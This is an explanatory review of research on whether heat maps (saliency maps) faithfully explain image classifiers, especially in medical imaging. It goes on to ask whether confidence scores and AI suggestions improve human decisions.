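Adebayo and colleagues compared these heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked very similar to its output, even though the edge detector uses no trained model. To explain this, they analysed a one-layer network with a single three-by-three filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby filter outputs are positive. These outputs are all alike in a uniform area, so the gradient is the same throughout,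 but at an edge the pattern of positive outputs changes and the gradient changes with it. The edge therefore shows up in the map even if the filter's constants are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

Another reason a gradient-times-input map resembles the image is that the image is one of the two things multiplied. Even if the gradient is random noise, the product is a noisy copy of the image. The effect is strongest in images with a lot of black, such as handwritten digits, where every background pixel gets 0.

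Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can pass them without explaining anything. For example, a map of random noise generated from the network's constants would change whenever the constants changed.

### Did the choice of images cause the failures?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images Adebayo and colleagues used could have produced these results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network's output may also depend mainly on the digit, and the two maps can then look alike even if the method is faithful to both networks. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

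They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use a different part of the image from a random one:

- In one task, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- In another, the pictures contained a digit and sometimes a shape. One network learned to identify the digit and another learned to identify the shape.
- In the third, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

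On these tasks, both Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, both methods highlighted the one that determined the label. With the espresso and the baboon, for example, the trained network's map showed only the espresso, while the maps for networks not trained on the task showed both.

Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the model it explains, but dispute whether the original tests show that Guided Backpropagation fails this requirement in general. Their example pictures come from simple artificial tasks and cover only two methods, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never responds to training. On ordinary photographs, its maps are still uninformative because a viewer can't use them to tell a trained network from a random one.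 A developer who wants to use a method on chest X-rays would learn more by running the weight test on those images.

### Why methods disagree about the same output

Heat maps can differ because the methods measure different things, as in the linear example, or because they use different baselines. They can also differ when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a classifier might give a chest X-ray a cancer score of 0.9 if at least one of two nodules is visible, and 0.1 if neither is. Removing either nodule alone leaves the score at 0.9, so a method that removes one region at a time gives each nodule 0. A method that adds one nodule at a time to an image with neither gives each 0.8. The Shapley values, which average over both orders, are 0.4 each. All three results describe the classifier correctly, but a heat map of the first would suggest that the classifier had ignored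 the nodules.

Another source of disagreement is the comparison a user has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?" Suppose fur adds 3 to the model's scores (logits) for both breeds, and blue eyes add 1 to the husky score only. The fur is then the main reason for a high husky score, but it contributes nothing to the choice between the two breeds. Most heat maps answer only the first question, which users may not realise.

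Different attribution methods can give very different results. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues that found little correlation among a range of these methods. Neely and colleagues also argue that agreement between methods is a poor measure of quality, because it assumes that one of them is already nearly ideal.

### Small changes to the input

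A small change to an image can alter its heat map considerably while the output stays almost the same. For example, a model might output the larger of two inputs. With inputs of 5.01 and 5.00, the gradient is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. With 5.00 and 5.01, the gradients swap, but the output is still 5.01. Both maps are correct, since the output depends on a different input in each case.

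Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analyse a simple one-layer model and show that the change in its gradient map is at most

curvature × (size of the weights)² × change in the input

where curvature is the fastest rate at which the slope of the output changes. Gradient maps are therefore stable when the slope changes gradually and can be unstable when it changes abruptly. A similar limit holds for integrated gradients. A radiologist who compares maps from two nearly identical X-rays shouldn't assume that a different map means a different finding.

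### What complete attributions can't show

A positive attribution does not always mean that increasing the input would raise the output, although people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail for any method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

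For example, two lenders might each use a model that scores applicants by income alone. Both models give 0.2 at a baseline income of $20,000 and 0.5 at the applicant's income of $40,000. The first model's score rises steadily with income, including beyond $40,000, while the second's peaks at $35,000 and is falling at $40,000. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for income in both models, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution whether a higher income would help. If the models also added points for other inputs, linearity would keep the attribution for income at 0.3.

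The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is interested in, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes models that behave in any chosen way near the input and change as needed elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the input, such as rising or falling. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of recognising any falling model, and specificity the lowest chance of recognising any rising one. The theorem states that

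specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The limit also means that a rule that recognises every falling model at least 90% of the time will recognise at least one rising model no more than 10% of the time.

This is a worst-case result, and networks trained in practice could behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether they do by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the change little better than guessing. On the tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better. On the images, all the methods performed close to guessing.

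The image experiments tested individual pixels, whereas a radiologist looks at a whole highlighted region. The experiments therefore give little evidence about whether the region as a whole matters, although Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of inputs. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM is not complete in this sense, but that is no evidence that Grad-CAM does better.

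The attribution of 0.3 still correctly accounts for the difference from the baseline. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. For small enough changes to an input, the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds. For larger changes, a user can run the model on altered inputs and look at the results. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray affects the output, detecting an effect of 1% more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. This calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

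### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The most common test of faithfulness also runs the model on altered images. A deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test adds the pixels to an empty image in the same order, and confidence should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

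The usual summary is the area under the curve. Suppose confidence starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as each quarter of the pixels is removed in the map's order. The area is 0.30. If removing pixels in random order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.55. A smaller area is better, so the pixels the map ranks highest matter more to the output than random ones do.

A map that looks more precise can do worse on this test. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of hand signs covered the whole hand and some of the surroundings, while a variant called Grad-CAM++ produced compact maps of the fingers. The compact maps were less faithful to what the network used. When the network saw only the regions they highlighted, its confidence fell by an average of 97%, because it also used the surrounding context.

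A deletion test can mislead, however. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that confidence may fall simply because the network has never seen anything like an image with holes in it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of replacement matters for a classifier of breast MRI scans. Their network was a Vision Transformer, so they could also hide image patches from it instead of painting over them. The table shows the areas for a random order and three of the methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the weights a transformer uses to mix information between patches.

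| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Patch hidden from the network | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random order. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so blacking out any patch probably disturbed the network. With hidden patches, all three methods clearly beat the random order. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two throughout, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not hold for a more accurate one. Elisha and colleagues tried several replacements on photographs and found consistent trends,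 so the choice of replacement doesn't always matter this much.

Researchers have tried to avoid unnatural images in other ways. One method, ROAD, fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise. Another, called remove and retrain, deletes the highlighted pixels from the training images and trains a new network on the altered images. If the pixels mattered, the new network should be much less accurate. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods performed about as well as a random ranking of pixels on this test. But the test takes a lot of computing and assesses the attribution method rather than an individual map. It also examines a new network instead of the one a hospital uses.

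A deletion score may be too unreliable to judge a single map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on a classifier of small photographs. The researchers removed pixels in different orders and replaced them with either the average colour or random colours. The scores varied widely between images and depended on these choices, and different measures of faithfulness did not appear to measure the same thing. An average over many images can still support a choice between methods, but it doesn't establish that a particular map is faithful.

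Deletion can also miss duplicated evidence. In the two-nodule example, deleting one nodule leaves the score at 0.9, as if it didn't matter. An insertion test would reveal its effect, because adding either nodule to an image with none raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Attempts to make maps more faithful

Some methods search directly for the pixels that affect the output. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained a second network to mask each image so that the classifier could still recognise the object from the part inside the mask but became uncertain when it saw only the rest. The masks located objects with an error of 33% when the classifier kept changing during training, compared with 36% when it was fixed. But Phang and colleagues warn that masks trained with a changing classifier show what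 classifiers in general could use, so they may be unsuitable for explaining a particular one. A heat map that fits closely around a lesion may therefore be a less accurate guide to what the model used than one that fits loosely.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for the pixels sufficient to preserve the model's response. For each image, it optimises three separate masks for 500 steps each and takes their median. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to rank the parts of an image by importance. With three refinement steps per image, it had the best overall results on deletion and insertion tests with ImageNet photographs. Methods designed around removing pixels have a natural advantage in tests that remove pixels, so these results are less impressive than good results on an unrelated test.

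More faithful heat maps can be less stable and slower to compute. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) studies networks that outline objects, using a method that combines gradients with the effect of removing whole regions. This method beat both gradient methods on deletion tests in every completed run, but it was slower than both and less stable than the better of the two. Removing regions without using gradients gave the most faithful but least stable maps.

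Researchers have extended these tests to models that answer questions about images in words. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports that its maps for a model with 3 billion parameters matched or beat those from Grad-CAM and several other methods on deletion and insertion tests. *AnswerMap* (2026) derives a map from the model's answers, then asks the model to point at the object and checks whether the point falls in a highlighted area. It also deletes the highlighted region and repeats the question, then does the same with a random region of equal size. The answer should change more often when the highlighted region is deleted. This comparison helps separate the effect of losing the evidence from the effect of having a hole in the picture.

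Bhusal and colleagues change the classifier instead of the heat map method. They train it on images altered to cause errors, so that small changes affect its output less, and they smooth the values in one of its inner layers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this raised an index of how concentrated gradient maps are from 0.49 to 0.67. The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the images, and their faithfulness on the ROAD test did not fall. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 81% on CIFAR-10 and from 96% to 67% on a set of larger photographs.

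## Can a heat map reveal that an output is wrong?

Even a faithful heat map helps a radiologist catch errors only if wrong outputs tend to come with maps that look wrong. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, heat maps could help doctors see whether a model uses the same areas of an image as they do or irrelevant ones. For this to expose errors, four things have to be true:

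- The map reflects what the output depended on.
- When the output is right, the map usually covers the finding.
- When the output is wrong, the map usually covers something else.
- The map exposes errors that the confidence score would miss.

Suppose software flags 100 findings, 60 of them correctly, and the heat map misses the relevant area for 24 of the correct flags and 20 of the wrong ones. A flag with a misplaced map then has a 45% chance of being wrong (20 in 44), only slightly above the 40% for all flags. If the map missed for only 3 of the correct flags, that chance would be 87% (20 in 23). How useful a misplaced map is as a sign of error therefore depends heavily on how often maps are misplaced for correct flags.

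### Do right outputs come with well-placed maps?

Early benchmarks compared heat maps with the true position of the disease. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays with outlines of each pneumothorax or boxes around each pneumonia. It scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the heat map's strongest pixels lie inside the marked area and cover most of it. It also scored a single mask, the same for every patient, made by averaging all the marked areas in the training and validation images.

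| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heat map method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same average mask for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only one method, XRAI, beat the fixed mask on both diseases, and its maps changed too little when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Networks trained to locate disease did much better, so these results are weak evidence about products such as Lunit's, whose maps come from networks trained that way.

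*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but the strongest point on its heat map landed inside the true outline 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose, and 66% less often for lung lesions. Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings. On a measure of overlap, it beat the radiologists for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material).

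These comparisons covered only findings the classifier had correctly detected, so misplaced maps were common even when the output was right. Saporta and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a misplaced map whether the network relied on the wrong area, or relied on the right area and the mapping method misrepresented it. In the second case, a radiologist who trusted the map would reject a correct output.

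### A test at three sites

Good positioning of heat maps matters less if the maps of wrong outputs are still noticeably worse than those of correct ones. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether they are. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on other NIH patients and on patients at Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each combination of an image and a possible finding as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per network from 25,554 images.

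Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site. Some thresholds also transferred badly. At Stanford, DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to 1%, although the network still did fairly well at ranking images with oedema above those without it.

The researchers could compare Grad-CAM with radiologists on 520 findings at Stanford. The map's strongest point fell inside the true outline for 57.5% of the findings with DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The rate varied widely between findings. DenseNet's maps located 96% of the enlarged hearts at NIH but only 5% of pleural thickening cases in Hanoi.

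To see whether the maps could expose wrong flags, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest:

concentration = (share of the map's total inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest region covers half the image and contains 80% of the map's total, the concentration is 1.6 (80% divided by 50%). A map spread evenly over the whole image scores 1. DenseNet's maps had a median concentration between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of them scored below 1. Most wrong flags therefore came with a map concentrated on the chest.

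The table shows the error-detection AUROC for flagged findings. The margin, which serves as the network's confidence, is the distance between the finding's logit and the flagging threshold's logit. The mirror check measures how little the score differs between the image and its left-right mirror image.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DenseNet-121** | | | |
| Map concentration | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
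| Margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Margin and mirror check | 0.646 | 0.625 | 0.669 |
| Margin, mirror check and map | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.646 |
| **ViT-B/16** | | | |
| Map concentration | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Margin | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| Margin and mirror check | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.676 |
| Margin, mirror check and map | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.678 |

Map concentration was close to chance in five of the six cases and worse than the margin in all of them. The researchers fitted the combined scores on half of the NIH patients, as a developer would before selling the software to other hospitals. Adding the map never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in AUROC for either network at any site.

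The margin was a modest but useful guide. In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50%. At NIH, choosing flags by their maps raised the error rate slightly, from 64% to 65%.

### Why the map made detection worse in Hanoi

At NIH, among DenseNet flags with similar margins and mirror checks, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so a concentrated map counted slightly against a flag in the combined score. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right, and the same rule lowered the score's AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646. LIME and SHAP maps also performed at or below chance at NIH but above chance in Hanoi, which suggests that the change wasn't specific to Grad-CAM.

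A different mix of findings among the correct flags can produce this kind of reversal. Maps for an enlarged heart tend to be more concentrated on the chest than maps for infiltration (hazy shadowing in the lungs). Suppose each of two hospitals has 100 flags of each kind. At the first, 30 of the heart flags and 40 of the infiltration flags are right, so flags with concentrated maps tend to be wrong more often. At the second, 60 heart flags and 30 infiltration flags are right, so flags with concentrated maps tend to be right more often. Among flags of the same kind, the map may give no information at either hospital about which ones are right.

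The data fit this explanation fairly well. When Chapagai and colleagues analysed each finding separately, DenseNet's typical AUROC for map concentration was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Other differences between the datasets may have contributed. Five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, but software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the NIH flags counted as wrong probably mark real disease. The X-ray beam also passed through the chest from back to front in all the Hanoi images, but from front to back in nearly two in five NIH test images.

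Refitting the combined score with labelled local cases removed the harm in Hanoi but didn't clearly improve the detection of wrong flags at any site. It did help detect missed findings. At Stanford, adding the map raised the AUROC for this task by 0.030 with DenseNet and 0.052 with the transformer. A missed finding often came with an unusually concentrated map, probably because the network had responded to real evidence but its score fell just short of the threshold. Radiologists couldn't use this sign in products that show overlays only for positive findings, but monitoring software could.

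The study's measure treats the whole chest as the right place, so a map highlighting the wrong lung scores as well as one highlighting the lesion. A radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and judge whether there is anything there. Chapagai and colleagues had no radiologists use the maps, so their results show that this automatic check fails, but not whether a skilled reader could use the maps to catch errors. Some groups of images were also small, such as the 16 Stanford images with a pneumothorax.

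### The map and the score share their evidence

For many convolutional networks, a heat map can't be a second opinion on the confidence score, because both come from the same numbers. DenseNet-121 is one of them. Its last convolutional layer produces feature maps A_1 to A_K. The network averages each one over all positions, multiplies the averages by weights and adds a constant *b*:

logit = b + w_1 × mean(A_1) + … + w_K × mean(A_K)

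The class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced, uses the same weights but skips the averaging. Its value at position *u* is

M(u) = w_1 A_1(u) + … + w_K A_K(u)

Averaging M over all positions gives the weighted sum of the averages, since it makes no difference whether one adds the feature maps first or averages them first. Therefore

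mean of M = logit − b

If a map has four positions with the values 9, 1, −1 and −1, its mean is 2. With a *b* of −0.8, the logit is 1.2 and the confidence score is 0.77. A map with a value of 2 at all four positions gives the same score. The score determines the map's average, so the map adds only where the evidence lies. A radiologist who takes strong colours as further confirmation of a 0.77 score is counting the same evidence twice.

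For these networks, Grad-CAM gives the same map up to a constant factor, with negative values replaced by 0. The example becomes 9, 1, 0 and 0. The equation no longer holds exactly for the displayed map, but the map still comes entirely from the numbers that produced the score.

The location of the heat also revealed little about whether a flag was right. Among flagged findings, map concentration had little to do with correctness, although it measured something the margin didn't, since the two were almost unrelated. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false alarm results from strong apparent evidence of disease, and that this evidence lies in the chest just as real disease does. The transformer doesn't average its last feature maps in this way, so the equation doesn't apply to it, but its maps were no better at exposing errors.

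### Why did heat maps work better for polyps?

*The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) found a link between well-placed heat maps and correct outputs. The researchers ran four classifiers on 2,133 images of 376 bowel polyps from two Dutch hospitals. Each classifier labelled a polyp as benign or premalignant, and Grad-CAM produced a heat map. The researchers outlined every polyp and calculated how much of the heat map lay on it.

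All four classifiers were right more often when more of the heat map lay on the polyp. Each extra percentage point of the map on the polyp raised the odds of a correct output by 1.3% to 3.9%, depending on the classifier. Ten extra points would raise accuracy from 77% to roughly 83% for the classifier with the strongest link, and from 79% to about 81% for the one with the weakest. How much of the polyp the map covered mattered less, and the most accurate classifier was right more often when its map covered less of the polyp.

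The difference between the two tasks probably explains part of the contrast with chest X-rays. Every image in this study contained a polyp, and the classifier only had to decide which kind, so a map that highlights the surrounding bowel wall suggests that the classifier used the wrong tissue. When software wrongly flags a pneumothorax, the X-ray contains no pneumothorax to compare with the map. Thijssen and colleagues also compared each map with the exact outline of the polyp, which is a much stricter test than checking whether the map lies somewhere on the chest.

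But they didn't check whether the maps revealed errors that the classifiers' confidence scores would have missed. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.29 across all ten findings. If the same holds for polyps, misplaced maps may often come with low scores, and the scores alone might reveal many of the same errors.

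The link between better-placed heat maps and correct outputs may also not hold elsewhere. Chapagai and colleagues found it for DenseNet in Hanoi, but it did not hold everywhere they tested the model. Thijssen and colleagues call for validation at other hospitals and note that their classifiers performed poorly. Their best classifier was right 79% of the time, but more than nine in ten polyps were premalignant, so calling every polyp premalignant would have been right more often.

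Even so, the polyp result suggests a use for heat maps during a colonoscopy. If the heat map lies mostly beside the polyp, the doctor can move the camera and take another picture. Thijssen and colleagues recommend considering this, though they didn't test whether the second output is more accurate.

### Maps that exposed a misleading cue

The best-known successes of heat maps are in revealing flaws that affect many outputs. One such flaw is reliance on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that heat maps for a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common on horse pictures than on others. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show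 that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

The horse example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a map may highlight a watermark whether or not the network has learned to use it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 pictures. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it didn't help to tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

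The first kind of network did rely on the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Yet with all three kinds of network, five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average attribution. In a comparison of the first two kinds, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained only 2% to 3%.

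These maps may have been faithful. Watermarks can disturb a network trained without them, and a network trained with uninformative watermarks may have to account for them to recognize the animal underneath. But a viewer couldn't tell from the map whether the network used the watermark as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, so it may behave differently.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

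In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether heat maps help an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They tested four gradient-based methods of making heat maps.

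When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the maps highlighted it. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, often highlighted it too. On images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that the network was flawed. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. In an accompanying experiment with 200 people, those who saw heat maps didn't reliably reject the flawed classifiers, even after a warning about possible cues.

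*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges this negative conclusion. It proposes another way to evaluate explanations when the cue is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be able to detect the cue.

Some causes of error have no particular location in an image, so a heat map can't mark them. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the look of an entire image. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues trained networks to ignore everything outside the areas experts had marked as relevant. This improved accuracy on medical images that differed from the training data, but the networks whose maps moved furthest into the marked areas didn't consistently improve the most.

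Viviano and colleagues produced the opposite of the horse case in an artificial task. The network had to count crosses in pictures where a box in one corner revealed the answer. One version was trained on pictures with everything scrambled except the crosses, and it never learned to use the box. It worked well on new pictures, but its heat maps still highlighted the box, so an engineer who judged it by those maps would have wrongly rejected it.

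Looking at many heat maps together can make a recurring cue easier to notice. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, divide images into named parts, such as a dog's eyes or the background, and tabulate how much each part influences a model's outputs across a collection. They report that this can reveal reliance on backgrounds or watermarks even when the model's accuracy on unusual test images hardly changes.

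Once a map has suggested that a network may rely on a particular cue, an engineer can test this without using maps. Adebayo and colleagues did this to confirm which of their networks were flawed. They added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a network flawed if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

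## Do confidence scores and prediction sets improve people's decisions?

Showing a confidence score can improve decisions only if the person does better than the AI on the low-scoring cases. If 200 cases each have a calibrated score of 0.6, the AI is right on about 120 of them. A doctor who decides those cases herself gets about 40 more right than the AI if she is right 80% of the time, but about 20 fewer if she is right 50% of the time.

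According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people in a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy accepted the AI's recommendations more often when its confidence score was high, but their decisions didn't improve because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that people working without any AI were less accurate on the items about which the model was less certain.

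Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, also point out that a score calibrated on the model's information may not be right for someone who knows more. For example, an AI might use photographs of a mark on the skin to give each of 100 patients a 30% chance of skin cancer, and 30 of them have it. If 40 of the 100 say that the mark has changed recently, and 24 of those have cancer, the chance is 60% for them and 10% for the rest. A doctor who has asked about recent changes should never use the 30% figure. When the person has no extra information, Hullman and colleagues expect full automation to give the best decisions, although an organisation may still want a human in charge for liability reasons.

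Experiments on this question mostly involve people without relevant expertise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accept an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them used novices. The review includes displays of the AI's uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect, but cites only one study for this.

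### Can people learn to correct a miscalibrated score?

If a score is always too high, a regular user might learn to discount it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds each. In each round, a participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour the AI said had the most dots, and its confidence score. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the truth. The colours were equally common, so the score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

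The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four kinds of score.

| Kind of score | Best rule | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 0.5 | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 0.75 | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 0.25 | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 0.5 | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If *c* is the displayed confidence and *v* the chance that the participant gives the AI of being right, then

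ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here *b* is the participant's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to the score. This is the same correction as Platt scaling, except that the participant learns *b* and *w* from experience. After each round, both change in proportion to the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and *v*.

At the start, *b* averaged about 0.60 and *w* about 0.69, so a participant with those values would read a displayed 50% as about 65%. By the last round, in the overconfident group, *b* had fallen to −1.9 and *w* had risen to nearly 3. Someone with those values would read 50% as about 13%, and 80% as nearly 90%.

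Reversed scores were much harder to learn from, with 44% of participants in that group failing to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers define failure as getting no more than 60% right over the last 20 rounds. Most of those who failed with reversed scores stopped trusting high confidence. Their average *w* ended at 0.01, so they were practically ignoring the score, while the successful learners reached an average of −2.15.

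People have far less opportunity to learn in ordinary use than in the experiment. A radiologist may not find out whether a flag was right until days later, and for many patients may never find out. Errors are also rarer. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes two or three errors in 50 cases on average, compared with 25 in the experiment.

The scores were also unusually informative. An ideal observer could have used them to judge 97% of the answers correctly, equivalent to an error-detection AUROC above 0.99. The confidence margins that Chapagai and colleagues measured on chest X-rays had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69. Participants therefore had to find the right cutoff for a score that already ranked the cases almost perfectly, whereas experience can't fix a score that ranks them badly.

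### Scores from several AIs

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026, *AI, Take the Wheel*) organised a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems, and found that people and AI had different strengths. The question writers had chosen material to expose different weaknesses in each. For part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers of two AIs, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and then chose its official answer.

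The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI's answers were right 59.4% of the time. After seeing the AIs' suggestions, the teams were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% that someone would have reached if they always knew which of the two AIs to believe.

The confidence scores seem to have contributed little to this. A researcher watched the recordings and noted why teams changed their answers. Players cited a confidence score in 2.2% of these decisions, and following the scores led to a right answer 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for decisions based on the players' own knowledge. The tournament didn't vary the scores at random, so these figures can't establish what the scores caused.

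One problem was that the AIs' developers had produced the scores in different ways. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Players can't choose between such answers by comparing the percentages unless both systems are calibrated. They did get better at choosing by other means. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

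### A bare probability or a fluent explanation?

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with written explanations in two experiments with university students. The first used visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Each of 100 students solved ten puzzles, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI support, and the AI was right on six of the ten.

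Students working alone got 24.6% right, while the four groups with AI support averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among those four. When the AI was wrong, students who saw its probabilities for all the possible answers still found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who read an explanation by a language model.

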